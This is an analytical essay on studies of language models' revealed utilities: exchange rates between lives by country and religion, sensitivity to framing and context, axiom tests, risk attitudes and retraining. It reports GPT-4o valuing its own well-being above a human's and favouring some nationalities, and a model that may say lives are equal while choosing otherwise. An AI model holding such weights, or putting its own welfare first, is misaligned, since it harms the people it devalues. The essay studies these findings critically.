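The best-known result concerns what the researchers call exchange rates. They asked models to compare outcomes of the form "N units of X", such as different numbers of lives in different countries. For each country they fitted a logarithmic curve,

U(N) = a × ln N + b,

and calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as a given number in another. GPT-4o was willing to trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. It also traded about ten Christian lives for one atheist life, and valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American.

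This calculation avoids one of the difficulties with comparing people, because all the utilities belong to a single chooser. GPT-4o is in the position of Harsanyi's planner, and the exchange rates are something like the weights it puts on different people. The theorem doesn't specify those weights, and GPT-4o seems to have acquired them without anyone choosing them.

The size of the rate is harder to interpret. If two countries' curves have the same slope, a, then

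American lives per Japanese life = e^((b for Japan − b for the US) / a).

The gap between the countries is divided by the slope, which measures how much the model responds to the number of lives. A small gap can therefore produce a large rate if the model hardly responds to numbers. Here are two imaginary models, with a standard deviation of 1 for every outcome:

| | Slope | Picks one Japanese life over one American life | Picks ten American lives over one American life | Exchange rate |
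|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.2 | 63% | 63% | 10 |
| Second model | 1 | 95% | 95% | 10 |

The second model has a strong national bias and the first has a weak one. The first model's more obvious fault is that it often prefers saving one American to saving ten. Mazeika and colleagues left out any country or person whose logarithmic curve fitted badly, but a nearly flat curve can also fit well.

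The rate can also change with the number of lives, so a single figure holds at only one point on the curves. Suppose the slope is 1 for Japan and 0.8 for the United States, and one Japanese life is worth ten American lives. Ten Japanese lives are then worth about 178 American lives, and 100 are worth about 3,160.

A model may also infer facts that the wording doesn't state. If it reads that someone has saved 1,000 people in a country, it may infer that a disaster happened there. Its choice would then partly reflect what it inferred about each case, as well as how it weighs the lives.

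### What happens with a neutral option

In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell suspected that GPT-4o ranked countries because it had no option to rate lives as equal. They asked it to compare lives in the same 11 countries on a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle. GPT-4o chose "No preference" for every pair. When they removed that option, leaving a four-point scale, GPT-4o ranked the countries again.

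Their experiment shows that the ranking depends on how one asks, although it doesn't recalculate the exchange rates, because they averaged ratings and fitted no curves. But there are two explanations for the neutral answers.

GPT-4o may be indifferent, in which case the forced choice creates a preference it otherwise lacks. But the original method could register indifference. If GPT-4o had treated the countries as it treated $3,000 and a car, its answers would have averaged 50–50 and the countries would have ranked equally.

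Alternatively, preference training may have taught GPT-4o to *say* that all lives are equal without changing how it chooses when it can't give that answer. Mazeika and colleagues point out that the model may deny favouring any country if asked directly. Similarly, an employer can sincerely say that nationality doesn't matter and still favour some nationalities when hiring.

One could decide between these explanations by keeping the neutral option and offering the model a choice between two American lives and one Japanese life. A model that values lives equally should choose the two American lives. If it still answered "No preference", it would be declining to compare the options, like the person who can't rank being a soldier and being a priest.

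The forced choice is still relevant to some uses. A rescue robot that must pick one group can't answer "No preference", and a bias that only breaks ties could decide thousands of cases in the same direction. But favouring Japanese people over Americans when the numbers are equal is much less alarming than letting ten Americans die to save one Japanese person. A forced choice between equal numbers can show only the first, because the second also depends on how the model's choices change with the number of people in each group.

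Khan and colleagues also found that, in five leading models of the time, reversing the order of the answers to survey questions about values often shifted a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries. This seems to conflict with Mazeika and colleagues, who changed the language, spelling and option labels and found that the models' utilities hardly changed. The studies' designs explain part of the difference. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over both orders before fitting utilities, which removes much of the effect of order. They also measured agreement across very different outcomes, so a model could change its choices between outcomes it valued about equally and still score well.

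### The same choice in a news article or a Reddit post

Models usually make choices while doing some other task, so Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, repeated part of the utility experiment in different settings. They gave five models 50 outcomes and asked for choices in a bare question, a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post and a video script. The models could reason briefly before choosing. The five models included Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is much newer than GPT-4o.

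The overall ranking of outcomes was similar across the five settings. The average correlation between the rankings in two settings was 0.96, where 1 means the same order, but about 61 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of settings. The exchange rates between outcomes varied more. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest.

| | Median ratio of highest to lowest exchange rate | Lowest correlation between two settings' rankings of human-life outcomes |
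|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.69 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.15 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3 30B | 2.33 | 0.42 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 2.49 | 0.87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.68 | 0.96 |

Claude had the least stable exchange rates and the most stable ranking of human-life outcomes, which were averting one death or adding one year of life in each of seven regions. A model that always ranks averting a death above adding a year of life will get a fairly high correlation even if its ranking of regions changes, so the last column doesn't show that Claude has a fixed ranking of regions.

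Trhlik and colleagues also define "exchange rate" differently from Mazeika and colleagues. They gave "no change" a utility of 0 and divided one outcome's utility by another's, whereas Mazeika and colleagues looked for quantities with equal utility. A ratio can change sharply when its denominator is close to zero, which may explain why some pairs shifted by a factor of more than 20. The median is less affected by this. When Trhlik and colleagues compared outcomes with a fixed sum of money, the value of a human life still changed by a factor of about 1.9 between settings.

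Some of the changes would matter in practice. For six of the seven regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death there when it was reasoning within a school essay. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other settings. Mazeika and colleagues had also tested a change of context, by placing their questions after records of software work, and found little effect. But those records were unrelated to the choice, whereas a school essay gives the model a reason to write for a particular reader.

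We can't tell from the experiment whether the model's preferences change or only its guess about what the reader wants to hear. Either way, a designer who measures a model's utilities with bare questions can't assume that the same utilities will apply when the model writes news articles.

### Do the models satisfy the axioms?

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested the axioms more directly, covering completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Models satisfied the axioms more often when they could reason before answering. The researchers then studied Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, in more detail by offering it choices such as a certain $5 or a 10 per cent chance of $100. The model took the gamble almost exactly when the gamble's average payout ($10 in this example) was higher than the certain amount.

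A model that treats every dollar alike maximises expected money. It is no more rational than a model that is cautious about large sums, since Bernoulli's cautious merchant also maximised expected utility, and it might give poor advice to someone who can't afford to lose.

Qwen3-4B was also strongly averse to unknown probabilities, preferring a bet with a known 50 per cent chance of winning to one with the same prize and unknown odds. That choice alone could mean that the model assigns the unknown bet a less than 50 per cent chance of winning. It would conflict with expected utility, as Ellsberg's example does, only if the model still preferred the known odds after the winning and losing outcomes were swapped. Emotional prompts had an even larger effect. When the researchers told the model to feel afraid, it almost never gambled, however good the odds were.

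Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, report a different attitude to risk. They had twelve models choose between investments, each described by its average return and its standard deviation. For example, one might return 5 per cent with a standard deviation of 10, and another 12 per cent with a standard deviation of 20. All twelve were risk averse, though how risk averse they were varied between companies.

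Differences in reasoning probably explain much of the conflict. Buchanan and Foster deliberately made the models answer with a single token (a word or part of a word), so the models couldn't work through a calculation first. Tak and colleagues compared models with and without reasoning and found that reasoning made them favour the option with the higher average payout more often. The questions also differ. A gamble's average payout is easy to calculate, but a list of returns and standard deviations doesn't determine how much risk is too much. The models' training data probably includes plenty of financial advice that recommends caution.

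The twelve models ranked investments with almost perfect consistency and nearly always rejected one that was worse in both respects. But moving an option to another position in the list could change how much a model valued it. Adding a third investment that was clearly worse than one of the original two could also change how strongly a model preferred one of those two. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of the models' preferences is fairly stable but the strength of those preferences is not. This is a problem for exchange rates, which depend on the strength of preferences.

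*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2025) seems to contradict the finding that reasoning helps. The researchers fitted many kinds of utility function to the choices six small models made between lotteries. The best function predicted 94 per cent of choices for one model trained to follow instructions but only 60 per cent for a reasoning model, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing.

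Their questions may account for some of this, because some pairs of lotteries had the same average payout. A model that maximises expected money is indifferent between such lotteries, and if it breaks ties at random, no utility function can predict what it will pick. If half the pairs were like this, even a perfect maximiser of expected money would be predictable only about 75 per cent of the time, so ties alone would not explain a figure as low as 60. The reasoning model was also small and had been trained to imitate a larger one, so its choices may have been less coherent than Qwen3's.

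### Paying more for a worse game

The St Petersburg game, which has an infinite average payout, provides another test. In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 28 models for the most they would pay to play. With some randomness in the models' answers, the median was $10, and 26 of the 28 named a finite sum. People also offer small amounts, so the models look cautious in a similar way.

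The researchers then limited the game to 20 tosses, which makes its average payout $21, and 26 of the 28 models based their offers on that figure. The shorter game never pays more than the original and sometimes pays less, so anyone who would pay at most $10 for the original should pay no more than that for the shorter one. Yet many of the models offered more for the shorter game.

No utility function that increases with money can explain both answers. A flattening curve like Bernoulli's could explain only the $10, and a straight line only the $21. Most likely, the models calculate an average when they can and otherwise repeat the sort of number that people give. Buchanan and Foster's models rarely made this kind of mistake, perhaps because the better and worse options appeared side by side.

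### Good decisions from bad probabilities

A model can also maximise expected utility and still do badly because its probabilities are wrong. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models a series of programming jobs that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. They chose each job so that the model had an even chance of being able to do it. Before each job, the model estimated its chance of success and decided whether to accept.

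Every model was overconfident. If a model puts its chance of success at 80 per cent, the job looks worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = $0.60, although jobs in this series were worth nothing on average. Given their own estimates, the models chose roughly as expected utility theory recommends. Some models improved with experience. After several failures, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted only about half the jobs and made a profit. Its estimates fell much less than its acceptance rate, which Barkan and colleagues take as a sign of risk aversion. GPT-4.1 kept accepting jobs and roughly broke even.

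They could separate beliefs from preferences because they asked for the probabilities. Choices alone often don't allow this. If a model turns down a bet, it may think that winning is unlikely or it may not value the prize. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, examined the problem with a formula in which the chance of picking an option is proportional to

e^(α × the option's expected utility).

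α sets how reliably the agent picks the better option, like the temperature in the Bradley-Terry formula. In simulations, a realistic number of choices was enough to estimate α, but not to tell the agent's beliefs apart from its utilities.

Helzner tried the method on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using insurance claims and bets on urns. He varied the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, and found a clear effect on α in two of the four combinations of model and task. The method compares one model under different conditions on the same task, so it can't show that one model is more rational than another.

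### A perfect maximiser with unequal weights

Even a model that passed all these tests might not be a utilitarian. Suppose a model gives each American life a value of 1 and each Japanese life a value of 10. It can save five Americans for certain, or take a 60 per cent chance of saving one Japanese person. It calculates 5 for the first option and 0.6 × 10 = 6 for the second, so it takes the gamble. The model satisfies all four axioms, and would do so whatever weights it used. A utilitarian who thinks each person would gain equally from being saved compares 5 with 0.6 and saves the Americans.

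Utilitarians don't have to value every rescue equally. If people in one country live a few years longer on average, saving one of them may do slightly more good. But that could justify only a small difference, far less than ten to one.

Equal weights wouldn't be enough either. On a logarithmic curve, going from one life saved to ten adds as much utility as going from ten to 100. Suppose a model used this curve to choose between gambles, with the same curve for every country. It would be indifferent between saving ten people for certain and tossing a coin to save either 100 people or one, because

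ln 10 = ½ × ln 100 + ½ × ln 1.

A utilitarian would toss the coin, which saves 50.5 people on average. GPT-4o's logarithmic curves don't prove that it would make this mistake, because the curves come from choices between sure outcomes and may partly reflect how reliably it distinguishes large numbers. Finding out would require offering models gambles on numbers of lives.

A model could also have the opposite fault. If it counted every life equally when outcomes are certain but followed Buchak's cautious rule when they are uncertain, it would rank sure outcomes as a utilitarian does but violate independence.

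Utilitarians count the welfare of all sentient beings, so a utilitarian machine could count its own welfare if it had any. But it would need a reason to think that it had some, and it could not give its own welfare extra weight. GPT-4o's choice of its own well-being over an American's is compatible with expected utility theory, but it would be utilitarian only if GPT-4o would actually gain more than the American.

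In a sacrificial dilemma such as the transplant case, a model may recommend killing one unnamed person to save five others. That answer agrees with act utilitarianism about the case, but it doesn't reveal how the model would weigh people from different countries. The model with weights of 1 and 10 would kill one American to save five others, but it would refuse to kill one Japanese person to save five Americans, because 10 is more than 5. Someone who saw only the refusal might think the model was following a rule against killing. To tell the difference, a tester has to keep the act the same and vary who the victims are and how many there are.

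### Changing the utilities

If the weights a model gives to outcomes are wrong, its developers can try to train new ones. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to match a simulated citizens' assembly. For each question, a larger model played six American citizens, with backgrounds drawn from census data, who each chose between two outcomes. The researchers trained Llama to pick each outcome about as often as the citizens did. On new questions, its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73 to 91 per cent.

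This shows that training can change a model's choices on questions it hasn't seen, but the target isn't utilitarian. Each citizen has one vote, so a majority with mild preferences can outvote a minority with much more at stake, as in the recipe example. The citizens are also all American, so Japanese people would have no vote on a question about American and Japanese lives.

Buchanan and Foster trained a model to follow a formula with a preset level of risk aversion instead of people's votes, and its investment choices closely matched that level. The same method could presumably teach a model to count every life equally. Developers would still have to check that the model did so both when writing a school essay and when answering a bare question.
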